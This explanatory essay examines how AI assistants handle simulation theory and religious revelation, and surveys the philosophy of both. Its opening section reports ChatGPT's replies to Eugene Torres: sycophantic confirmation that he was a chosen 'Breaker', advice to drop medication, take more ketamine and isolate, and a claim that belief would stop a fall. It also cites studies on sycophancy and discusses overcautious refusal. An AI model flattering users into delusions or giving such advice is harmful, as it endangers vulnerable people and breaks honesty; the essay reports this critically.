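# How AI assistants can discuss simulation theory, religion and mystical experience without confirming personal revelations

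## General ideas, personal revelations and the case of Eugene Torres

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for spreadsheets and recipes, but also to ask whether the world is what it seems, whether God speaks to anyone, or what a vision meant. Much of this is speculative metaphysics, meaning claims about the ultimate nature of reality that present evidence does not settle. An assistant can discuss such claims much as an encyclopedia or a good teacher would. Some people also ask it to confirm that one of these ideas reveals a hidden truth about their own life, and that request needs a different answer.

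Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (June 2025) describes a case from that year. The case shows in unusual detail how a user moved from the first kind of question to the second.

### The exchange

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, started using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2024 for financial spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began discussing simulation theory with it, the idea that we live in a digital copy of the world controlled by a powerful computer or an advanced society. He had just been through a difficult breakup and felt fragile.

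The first reply that Hill quotes was still mostly general. It described an intuition, attributed to "many people", that "something about reality feels off, scripted or staged". It then shifted to Torres himself, with a question about whether he had ever had moments when reality "glitched". The question asserted nothing about him, but it was leading, because a glitch is a fault in a program and anyone who offered an example would already be describing a memory in the theory's terms. Torres answered that he hadn't, really, but that he did sense a wrongness about the world.

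ChatGPT agreed, and its replies grew longer and more rapturous. Soon it told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", who were "souls seeded into false systems to wake them from within". In the published exchange, this is where a general claim became a personal revelation. The earlier text had been about what the world might be and what many people feel about it, but this reply gave Torres, an accountant, a secret identity and a task. It also treated the simulation as a fact rather than a theory, since Torres could be a soul in a false system only if the system was false. Hill prints only a few lines from a transcript of more than 2,000 pages, so smaller steps may have led up to this one.

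Torres then came to believe that he could escape only by unplugging his mind from this reality. He told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking and asked how to do it. ChatGPT told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medicine, to take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic, which it called a "temporary pattern liberator") and to have "minimal interaction" with people. He did all of this and cut ties with friends and family, but he kept going to work and asking ChatGPT for help with office tasks. He also asked whether he would fly if he jumped from the top of a 19-storey building while believing with his whole soul that he could. ChatGPT answered that he "would not fall" if his belief was complete.

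Torres said he was chatting with ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. About five days in, he wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. ChatGPT explained the message away as "the Pattern's hand", a panicked move by the false system.

Torres finally began to doubt the chatbot when he needed $20 to renew his ChatGPT subscription and its suggestions for getting the money failed. They included reciting a script to a co-worker and pawning his smartwatch. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote. ChatGPT replied that he had been supposed to break. As he pressed, it added that 12 other people had gone through the same thing, that he was the first to survive it and demand reform, and that he should alert OpenAI and the press. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Hill that this was still flattery. Like the Breakers claim, the confession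 offered a hidden truth, singled Torres out and gave him a task. When Hill's article appeared, he had given up the first revelation but accepted a second, believing that he was corresponding with a sentient AI and that his mission was to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

### What one case can establish

John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected to the article the day it came out. Hill had written in the opening sentence that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality and almost killed him. Gruber agreed that the chatbot's answers fed Torres's paranoia, and he did not defend them, but he found "zero evidence" that they caused it. His reasons were that someone who takes sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medicine and ketamine does not sound entirely well to begin with, and that Torres himself had brought up the simulation.

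The first reason is partly convincing. Hill reports that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality, but her sources for this are Torres and his mother. He was also taking a dissociative drug, so his case is poor evidence of what a chatbot can do on its own. The second reason is weaker. Torres raised a general question that many healthy people find interesting. In the published excerpts, the claim that he was a Breaker first appears in ChatGPT's text. Gruber calls the simulation question itself a delusion, and so overlooks the difference between that question and the belief about himself that Torres took from the conversation.

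Torres's case shows that a widely used assistant can produce a personal revelation for someone who asked about a theory, and then give him dangerous advice based on it. The transcript also shows the order of events. It doesn't show what Torres would have come to believe without ChatGPT, or how many other people would have gone the same way. His case seems to fit the view of Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, who says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

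Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT.) They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and markers of flattery or undue agreement in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. These findings suggest that the Torres transcript is not an isolated case, but the team recruited people who said they had come to harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users and the study can't separate cause from effect.

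Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) covers a similar case involving religion, a lawsuit that Michael Lines brought against OpenAI in July 2026. Lines alleges that weeks of exchanges led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God, and that the chatbot persisted even after he wrote that he feared he was delusional. In the published account, no court has yet tested these allegations, but they describe the same progression as in Torres's case, based on scripture rather than *The Matrix*.

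### Two kinds of claim and two kinds of response

A general claim is about reality as a whole and doesn't single out any living person, such as "we may be living in a simulation". A personal revelation is a claim that a hidden truth about one person's identity, mission or fate has come to light, such as "I was placed here to wake the others". The distinction doesn't depend on how strange the claim sounds. "Every human being is an immortal soul inside a computer" is very strange, but it is still a general claim because it gives the person who hears it no special role.

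The other pair of terms concerns the reply. An assistant affirms a claim when it presents the claim as true. It can do this outright, as in "Yes, you are one of them," or by building its next answer on the claim, which is easier to miss. The phrase "pattern liberator" in the advice on ketamine makes sense only if Torres was living in a false world, so the advice did not need to repeat that claim. The reply about the vanished message affirmed a claim in the same way.

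Acknowledging an experience or feeling means recognising that a person had it without accepting their interpretation of it, as in "That sounds like a frightening week, and I can see why it stays with you." In another of Hill's cases, Allyson, a 29-year-old mother who felt lonely and unseen in her marriage, asked whether ChatGPT could channel messages from her subconscious or a higher plane, as she believed Ouija boards did. ChatGPT answered, "You've asked, and they are here." It could have acknowledged what she was going through, starting with her loneliness, without claiming that spirits were present.

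With these terms in hand, an assistant can tell the same person "I don't know whether the world is simulated" and "nothing here shows that you were chosen" without contradicting itself. Call the first idea S, that the world is a simulation, and the second C, that this person has a special mission inside it. C requires S, so the probability of C is the probability of S multiplied by the probability of C given S:

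P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S)

Being unsure about S does not change P(C | S). If someone gives the simulation even odds, their chance of having been chosen is half of P(C | S), which could itself be one in eight billion or smaller. Even a person who was certain of the simulation would need a separate reason to think that its makers had chosen them. The philosophical argument for taking simulation seriously gives no such reason, because it deals with civilisations and populations rather than individuals.

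The second sentence, "Nothing here shows that you were chosen," is only about the evidence in the conversation, so the assistant can say it without claiming to know who has or has not received a mission. Similarly, an assistant can leave open whether God exists and speaks to people while declining, as many devout people would, to certify that a particular message on a particular night came from God.

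### Why long conversations drift towards agreement

The ordinary workings of the software could explain ChatGPT's replies to Torres, even though the replies look planned and the later "confession" described a plan.

A language model has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. It builds an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the context, which includes the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and, in some products, notes saved from earlier chats. The model's own earlier answers are also part of that context, with no label to separate checked facts from embellishment. By the time Torres asked how to unplug his mind, the context held many pages in which he was a Breaker in a failing prison. Instructions for getting out fit that text. The model could also have said that the earlier pages were invented, but that would have contradicted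 nearly everything before it. In a passage that appears in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, said that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory and to correct course.

Models can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Developers can cause this unintentionally. After the first stage of training, they have the model write many answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scores partly reflect what users like, this process rewards agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update of 25 April 2025 went wrong in this way. Among other changes, the update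 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Torres's conversation about simulation began in May, after the withdrawal, so the faulty update cannot be the whole explanation.

The two tendencies reinforce each other. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to show how. An imaginary user starts undecided, at 50%, about some yes-or-no fact, and revises her belief by the exact rules of probability. In each round, she voices an opinion that reflects her current leaning, the chatbot reports one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece of evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks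 or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.

Each piece of evidence shifts her odds by a factor of only 1.5 (the ratio of 3/5 to 2/5), but a surplus of twelve messages on one side shifts them by a factor of about 130, which takes her from undecided to more than 99% sure. Within 100 rounds, she almost never becomes that sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but she does half the time with one that is always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in one reply out of ten raises the rate measurably. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also reduces the danger only partly.

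This mechanism is possible, but we can't infer from it what happened in Torres's mind. If anything, the model may understate how hard it was to correct his belief. The model's user wants to learn a fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and honest replies give her real evidence about it. There is no comparable evidence on whether an accountant is a Breaker, so even the chatbot's impartial replies would have contained little that could correct him.

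Experiments on real models confirm that context changes their answers, though unevenly. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of assistants argue opposite sides of moral and safety questions for ten rounds, and asked them the same question before and after. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. In a companion experiment with one-sided persuasion, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in the actions the models chose kept growing as the conversation went on.

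Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on quarrels in which an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was at fault. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a profile of the student distilled from the chats, sycophantic replies rose by 45 percentage points. With the raw chats, they rose by 12 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so a developer can apparently train much of this effect away. None of these experiments involved a personal revelation, where the user may want agreement much more than in an everyday quarrel.

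### Two errors

An assistant that faces these questions can make two mistakes. It can confirm a revelation, outright or by building on it, as ChatGPT did for Torres. It can also refuse a sincere question or answer it as though it were a symptom. The second mistake gets less press coverage, but if a developer makes it a rule, it affects far more people, including students writing essays on scepticism, novelists, and believers who want to talk about prayer and are given a helpline number. Moore and colleagues, who had read the worst transcripts closely, still wanted tools that could distinguish cases that need clinical help from uses of the technology that are merely unconventional.

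Torres's first question deserved an ordinary answer about what simulation theory holds, why some philosophers take it seriously and why nobody knows whether it is true. A filter triggered by the word "simulation" would have stopped him and everyone else who asked, while one triggered by claims about a hidden identity would have let the conversation continue until ChatGPT wrote the sentence about the Breakers.

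## What the simulation argument says, and what it cannot say about one person

Most philosophical discussion of the idea that Torres raised goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true. Almost all civilisations like ours die out before they reach technological maturity, or almost no mature civilisation runs many simulations of people like its ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He did not argue that the third alternative is true, and a reader can accept his reasoning and still think that it is false.

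### From brains to a fraction

The argument assumes what philosophers call substrate-independence, the idea that conscious experience depends on the right kind of computation and not on the material that carries it out. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He doesn't try to prove this assumption.

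He then estimates the computing power needed. One brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 billion people have ever lived, for perhaps 50 years each, so simulating all their minds would take roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's own total is about ten times lower, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect his argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, using designs that already exist on paper, might manage 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the high estimate, it could simulate a million human histories in about 15 seconds. The surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators would need to fill in only what somebody was looking at. Bostrom calls a simulation of a civilisation's past an ancestor-simulation, and a civilisation capable of running them posthuman.

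With simpler letters than Bostrom's, his formula is:

f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Here f is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. A fraction p of human-level civilisations reach the posthuman stage, a fraction q of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each interested civilisation runs N of them on average. The 1 stands for each civilisation's original history. For each original history there are, on average, pqN simulated ones. If all histories contain similar numbers of people, the fraction of histories that are simulated is about the same as the fraction of people who are.

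Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman (p = 0.01), that one in ten of those is interested (q = 0.1), and that each interested civilisation runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000). Then pqN is 1,000 and f is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. With the same p and N, f would fall to a half only if one posthuman civilisation in 10,000 were interested. Since N might be far more than a million, Bostrom concludes that f is close to 1 unless p or q is close to zero, which gives him his three alternatives.

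The last step applies the fraction to the reader, using what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then your confidence that you live in a simulation should be x. Bostrom compares this to carrying a stretch of "junk DNA" with no noticeable effects. If 60% of the population carries it and you have never been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it, however much your life differs from other carriers' lives.

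The simulation argument doesn't settle which of its three alternatives is true, so it doesn't fix the probability that we are in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) speaks only of a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number. The philosopher David Chalmers has put the probability at at least about 25%, while Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts it between 0.1% and 1%.

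### An error and its repair

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out that the formula is mistaken because histories may contain very different numbers of people. For example, one civilisation might die out after 999 billion lives, while another becomes posthuman after only one billion and runs 100 simulations of its past. Half of the civilisations become posthuman and all of those run simulations, so the formula implies that 50/51, or 98%, of people live in simulations. But 100 billion people live in simulations and 1,000 billion do not, so the true fraction is about 9%.

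Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs to the argument. The first adds the assumption that civilisations which never run many simulations are not astronomically more populous than those which do. A difference of up to a millionfold would not undermine the argument, given enough simulations. The second compares only people at a similar point in history, such as those who share the same rank when people are ordered by how close they were born to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history can contain only one person with a given rank, so even a long, crowded history that never leads to simulations adds at most one person to the comparison.

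*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious mistakes in both repairs, which emerged during an attempt to write them out in formal logic. It also proves corrected versions, but describes them as much less impressive than the originals seemed, partly because words like "significant" and "extremely small" had hidden how much depended on the numbers. So the basic reasoning still holds in a weaker form, and the 99.9% in the worked example is an illustration rather than a measurement.

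### Objections to the premises

Many philosophers doubt that a simulated brain would have experiences. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats John Searle's well-known argument that a simulated mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated storm does not get the computer wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. A critic has to identify something that the simulation lacks and that matters for consciousness.

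Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues against taking the simulation possibility seriously, and suggests that a simulation may lack the electrical oscillations in living neurons, which software might represent without having. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a running computer affect one another, so a simulation could reproduce the pattern of the oscillations as well as describe it. Which level of detail matters for consciousness is still an open question. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median respondent gave a 90% probability that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, but expert opinion doesn't resolve the dispute.

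The computing premise has drawn objections from physics. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of the universe must include truths that no algorithm can establish. It concludes that no computer could reproduce the universe and that the simulation hypothesis is therefore logically impossible. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that limits on what we can prove about a system are not limits on what a computer can run. This seems right, since a laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, although no algorithm can answer every question about where a pattern will end up. To rule out simulation this way, a physicist would have to show that no algorithm can compute how the universe changes from one moment to the next.

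Bostrom adds that his argument never required a complete universe, only one that looks complete to its inhabitants, and he gives the same answer to a 2025 paper by Vazza on the astrophysical obstacles. But if simulators can fake any measurement, hardly any laboratory result could count against the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom accepts that a direct test looks difficult, but points out that evidence about the first two alternatives, such as signs that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, would still change the odds that we live in a simulation.

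If the world might be a simulation, we may also have reason to doubt what we have learned in it about computers. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch objects that Bostrom's argument requires us to doubt our own physical make-up while trusting other evidence, and he sees no good reason to be so selective. Bostrom answers the general worry by saying that either we are in a simulation, and the third alternative is true, or we are not, and our evidence about computers is sound. This reply defends his three-way conclusion but doesn't settle how confident we should be in the third alternative.

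The indifference principle has critics too. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) rejects the inference from the number of simulated minds to the conclusion that you are probably simulated. It holds that what you should expect depends on what an ideal method of induction would predict from your present state, not on how many similar minds exist elsewhere. *Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes an argument that moves in small steps from cases of certainty to cases of near-certainty. If no simulation could have experiences like yours, you can be certain that you are not in one, but this follows from a general fact about simulations. It doesn't require you to be nearly certain when a few simulations could have such experiences. Bostrom can still point out that if everyone bet on belonging to the majority, almost everyone would win.

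Nobody knows much about the simulators' motives. When Godfrey-Smith asks why they would create many simulations, Chalmers answers that scientific curiosity would give them a reason, though ethics, expense or lack of interest could outweigh it. He also notes that a sceptic who allows a 10% chance that conscious simulated people are possible, and an independent 10% chance that someone makes enough of them, must accept a 1% chance that most humanlike beings live in simulations.

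The probability that we live in a simulation also depends on how we divide the alternatives. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) merges Bostrom's first two, because both lead to a world without simulations. With the same evidence, starting with equal odds gives simulation a probability of one third if there are three alternatives and up to one half if there are two. An assistant that tells a user "nobody knows" is therefore describing the state of the argument accurately.

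### Why the argument singles nobody out

*The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's website on the subject, quotes a reader who thanked him, perhaps as a joke, for proving "that my psychiatrist was wrong". The argument could not have refuted anything the psychiatrist had said about this particular patient.

The indifference principle applies only to people who lack information about whether their own experiences are more or less likely than others' to be simulated, and it gives them all the same probability. If f is 1000/1001, then that is Torres's chance of living in a simulation, and also the chance for his mother, for Bostrom and for anyone reading about them. Because the argument treats each person as a typical observer, it can't also provide a reason to think that one of them is exceptional. Someone who says "I was placed here to wake the others" is claiming to have special information. He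 would have to present that information, and it would have to support his claim without the indifference principle.

A simulated history would include extraordinary people like Napoleon as well as ordinary ones, but its inhabitants couldn't use the argument to tell which of them the simulators cared about, if any. Even if every simulation contained exactly one chosen person, a typical inhabitant of a history of 100 billion people would have at most a one in 100 billion chance of being that person.

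Even a real assignment from the simulators would have no obvious authority. Schwitzgebel concludes from the suffering in our world that its makers, if it has any, are probably cruel, careless or unable to help. One simulator he imagines is a foolish adolescent gamer in a parents' basement. Someone who had somehow established that such a being wanted something done would still have to ask whether it was worth doing.

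### Simulations built around one person

Bostrom came closer to singling someone out in 2003, when he considered "me-simulations", which contain the full mental life of only one person. The rest of humanity would be "shadow-people", simulated just well enough to keep that person from noticing anything odd, so that person would be the only conscious one in their world.

Bostrom replies that an ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion minds and a me-simulation contains one, so there would have to be about 100 billion times as many me-simulations as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in them. If brains account for nearly all the computing, as he assumes, simulators who divided their computing power equally between the two kinds would get at most as many minds from me-simulations as from ancestor-simulations, and fewer if shadow-people took any computing power to run.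 Simulators would have to favour me-simulations heavily for most simulated people to live in one.

Someone would need evidence that simulators do favour single-mind simulations before applying this possibility to an actual reader. Even then, being alone in a simulation would not make the reader special, because nearly every mind would be. A "Breaker" would also have no role, because there would be nobody else to wake.

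Philosophers do disagree about less extreme small simulations, such as a single city, or a world that began ten years ago with false memories in place. Chalmers argues that even with a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, the large ones would still contain a thousand times as many people. He adds that a convincing small world is hard to build, because people remember conversations with faraway friends, and producing the friends' side of a conversation requires something close to simulating them.

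Schwitzgebel thinks the computing power needed for a large simulation could outweigh these points. Our own models of the whole planet, such as climate models, don't represent individual people. He argues that whatever probability someone gives to our being in a simulation, they should assign a substantial part of it to worlds so small that many of our ordinary beliefs are false. Chalmers himself would give such worlds at least a one in ten chance if we are in a simulation. An honest assistant therefore can't tell a worried user that philosophers have ruled them out. It can say that philosophers are reasoning about kinds of simulation, and that nobody has offered evidence that this user is in one.

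Bostrom's FAQ discusses a harder case under the heading "What if one is Elon Musk?" An extremely famous or influential person might be astonished to be in such a position, given billion-to-one odds. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning murky, but he follows it through. If simulators find outstanding figures more interesting, and run many partial simulations in which only those figures and a few others are conscious, then high-profile people would have a disproportionate share of all human experiences. Such a person would have an extra reason, beyond the one everyone has, to believe they are in a simulation.

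This is a real exception to the rule that everyone gets the same answer, but it requires the person's prominence to be a matter of public record already. The reasoning goes from that prominence to a simulation, whereas a personal revelation goes from the simulation to a hidden importance that nobody else can see. The reasoning also doesn't imply that anyone, however famous, has a mission. For someone who is not prominent, it counts slightly against being in a simulation of this kind, since those simulations would contain few conscious ordinary people.

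### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) went further than Bostrom and drew conclusions about how to live. He argued that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, care less about others, live more for today, be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep the famous people around them interested. Someone in a crisis could easily read this as instructions.

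Hanson's reasoning depends on guesses about why our descendants would run simulations, and he suspects that most would do it for entertainment. He imagines a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one night so that a visitor from the future can attend. A simulated guest who knew this would try to keep the visitor from getting bored or leaving, and would have no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would include neither. Hanson adds that we know nothing so specific. His advice is based on averages over many possible simulations, and it applies to everyone who might be in one.

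In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), a mailing-list message, Hanson quotes an early reader, Hal Finney, who had counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that so much depended on what the simulators wanted. The objection is serious because a different motive can reverse the advice. Hanson says that if our descendants like to play a moral God, we might do well to live praiseworthy lives. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a belief in a simulation whose creator uses it for training. It cites Hanson to show that believing in a simulation does not make anyone considerate, since what the belief implies depends on what the simulation is for.

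A reader couldn't use Hanson's advice to conclude that the events around them were pivotal, or that their neighbours mattered less, without knowing who was watching this particular simulation and what they wanted from it. Hanson doesn't claim to know either. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that others partly cancel them out. His own advice for life in a simulation is to brush your teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to other people and animals, which is close to the opposite of what ChatGPT told Torres.

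### Whether a simulated world is real

A person can draw a dangerous conclusion from the simulation hypothesis without claiming any special role. They may think that if the world is a simulation, heights, traffic and other people are not real, and nothing that happens in it matters. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003), written for the film's official website, argues that this is a mistake.

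Chalmers argues that the idea that we have always lived in something like the Matrix amounts to three claims about the world: physical processes are computational underneath, beings outside our space and time created them, and our minds are separate from the physical world but interact with it. (The third claim drops out if our brains are part of the simulation, as in Bostrom's version.) People have believed things like each of these without concluding that there are no tables. Physicists learned something about what tables are when they discovered that tables consist mostly of empty space and quantum fields, and he thinks finding a layer of bits below the particles would be the same kind of discovery.

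Chalmers developed the view in his book *Reality+* (2022). In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he sums up the book's position in three theses: if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real; we can't know that we are not in one; and we can live a good life in one.

A fall from a simulated building is therefore a real fall. Gravity is one of the regularities of the simulated world, and the person will feel the injuries when their body hits the ground. Bostrom reaches the same practical conclusion when he says that ordinary scientific study of our world is the best guide to how simulators have set it up. Torres could avoid falling by believing completely only if belief suspended the laws of the simulation, and neither philosopher claims that it does. Chalmers does leave open whether anything survives the death of a simulated body, but that is a reason to be uncertain about death, not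 to expect a safe exit.

Some philosophers reject Chalmers's view of simulated objects. Terry Horgan, whose criticism Chalmers answers, holds that a person in a simulation would have mostly false beliefs about their surroundings. But on Horgan's view, the pain of an injury would be just as real, and jumping from a height would still regularly be followed by injury. So an assistant can give the same answer about physical danger without taking a side.

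Whether other people are real is a harder question than whether tables are. If you are conscious and part of a simulation, then the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and anyone simulated in the same detail as you is conscious too. In the large simulations that Bostrom's argument is mainly about, your neighbours have the same status as you. Shadow-people would be an exception because they would behave just like human beings without having experiences, but Bostrom and Chalmers both doubt that this is possible. Even if you accept that you are in a simulation, and use the one-in-ten chance that Chalmers allows for a small world, there is a nine-in-ten chance that you live in a large one, where your neighbours can be hurt.

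Chalmers also compares *The Matrix* with *The Truman Show*, the film about a man whose town is a television set and whose friends are actors. He thinks Truman's situation is the more disturbing of the two, though most people think the opposite. Nearly everything the Matrix's inhabitants believe about their surroundings is true, whereas Truman is wrong about almost everything beyond his immediate environment. Chalmers writes that if we found out we had always been in the Matrix, we would soon get used to it, but if we found out we were in Truman's position, "we might well go insane". Bostrom's argument gives a person no reason to go from the idea that they live in a simulation to the belief that the world has been staged around them, as Truman's was.

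## How religious traditions judge claims of private revelation

Nothing in the simulation argument implies that anyone has a mission, but in the Bible God sends Moses to Pharaoh and Gideon to war. A believer who asks an assistant to confirm that God has spoken to them is asking about something that, according to their religion, has happened before. Religious authorities have been reluctant to confirm such claims for centuries, partly because they believe that God does speak to people and so care a great deal about mistakes. Catholics use the term private revelation for a message said to come from God to an individual after the age of the apostles, and the Vatican has a written procedure for judging such messages.

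### Hobbes and Locke

Thomas Hobbes wrote at the end of the English Civil War, when self-declared prophets were a political problem as well as a religious one. In *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, the third part of *Leviathan* (1651), he finds no argument that would oblige anyone else to believe a man who says that God has spoken to him directly. If the man says that God spoke to him in a dream, he has told us only that "he dreamed that God spake to him", and Hobbes thinks most dreams have natural causes, including a high opinion of one's own godliness. Hobbes explains a reported vision or voice as a dream between sleeping and waking, by a man who didn't notice that he had dozed off. He explains a claim of inspiration as a strong desire to speak for which the man can't give a sufficient natural reason.

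Hobbes accepts that God can speak to people privately, but the listener has only the person's word for it, and that person may be mistaken or lying. He notes that of the 400 prophets a king of Israel consulted before a battle, only Micaiah was a true prophet. He takes two requirements for a true prophet from the Bible: the prophet must perform a miracle whose result comes soon, and he must teach only the established religion. Hobbes thought miracles had ceased, so nobody in his own day could meet both requirements.

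Many Christians deny that miracles have ceased. The second mark also suits rulers, since Hobbes treats revolt against God as revolt against the king. A believer can add that the argument concerns only other people's doubts, because Hobbes says that those to whom God has spoken may understand it well enough. These are fair replies, but they don't help the listener judge the claim. An assistant reading a user's account of a dream is in the listener's position, and it knows less about the user than a neighbour would.

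Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, asked what the person who has the experience may conclude from it. His chapter "Of Enthusiasm" first appeared in the fourth edition of 1700, as Boespflug and Pasnau note in *Locke on Enthusiasm*. He used "enthusiasm" to mean taking one's own fancies for divine revelation, without reasons. When such people say that they see a truth by an inner light, Locke asks whether they see that the statement is true or that God revealed it. Anyone can see that a theorem in Euclid is true without thinking that God revealed it. A thought whose source the person can't trace may also come from their own imagination or, as Locke seriously allowed, from some spirit other than God.

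The believer therefore needs support for the claim "God is the source of this", and strong conviction doesn't provide it. Without some other reason, they accept the message because it is a revelation, and think it is a revelation because they believe it so firmly. Locke points out that zealots on opposite sides are equally sure, so if certainty proved divine origin, God would be the source of contradictory messages. St Paul was certain that he was called to persecute Christians.

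Locke accepts revelation, and his examples from the Bible involve outward signs. Moses had a burning bush and a rod that turned into a serpent, and Gideon asked for a sign even after an angel had sent him. Locke also accepts that God sometimes enlightens people or moves them to good actions without any sign. They can then check the message against reason and Scripture. If it agrees with both, they can safely follow it, even though it may not be a direct revelation from God.

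Some philosophers answer that an inner experience can justify a person's belief without outside support, much as seeing does. Locke's argument doesn't rule this out, because he is attacking confidence, and an experience may be more than that. A more awkward objection is that he judges new messages by Scripture, which he calls attested revelation, but he knows about the signs that attest it from Scripture itself.

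### Paine and Kant

Thomas Paine, in *Age of Reason* (1794), used this weakness against the established religions. Paine believed in one God and didn't dispute that God could communicate with a person. But he argued that something God reveals to one person is a revelation to that person only. Once that person passes it on, it is hearsay to everyone else, and they have no duty to believe it. He applied this to the tablets of Moses and to the Koran, and he called the virgin birth "hearsay upon hearsay" because neither Mary nor Joseph left a written account.

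The usual reply is that people rightly believe most of history on somebody's word. Paine did so himself when he accepted that Jesus probably lived and died by crucifixion. Calling a report hearsay therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the two sides still have to argue about how good the witnesses are and how much evidence such an event needs. This reply works best for events that several people could have watched, but a message inside one person's head has a single witness. The claim that Torres was a Breaker had no witness, because nobody had received it before ChatGPT generated it.

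Immanuel Kant argued that nobody could ever know that a voice was God's, because human senses can't identify an infinite being (quoted in Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009, *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct*). But if the voice commands something contrary to the moral law, a person can know that it isn't God's and must treat it as an illusion, however majestic it seems. Kant's example was Abraham, whom God commands in Genesis to sacrifice his son Isaac and then stops at the last moment. Kant thought Abraham should have replied that he was quite certain he ought not to kill his good son, but not certain that this apparition was God.

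Kant's test can only rule messages out. A voice that tells someone to feed the hungry passes the test, but this doesn't show that the voice was God's. Bernard (2015) presents Kant's objection in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, a Jewish Theological Seminary commentary, and mentions that Kant also used it against an inquisitor who wants to put a heretic to death.

Søren Kierkegaard rejected Kant's verdict. According to *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, he held that faith can set an individual above universal moral rules, which makes an absolute duty to God possible, but that nobody can justify this duty rationally or communicate it publicly. If he is right, a person with such a duty can't expect anyone else to confirm it.

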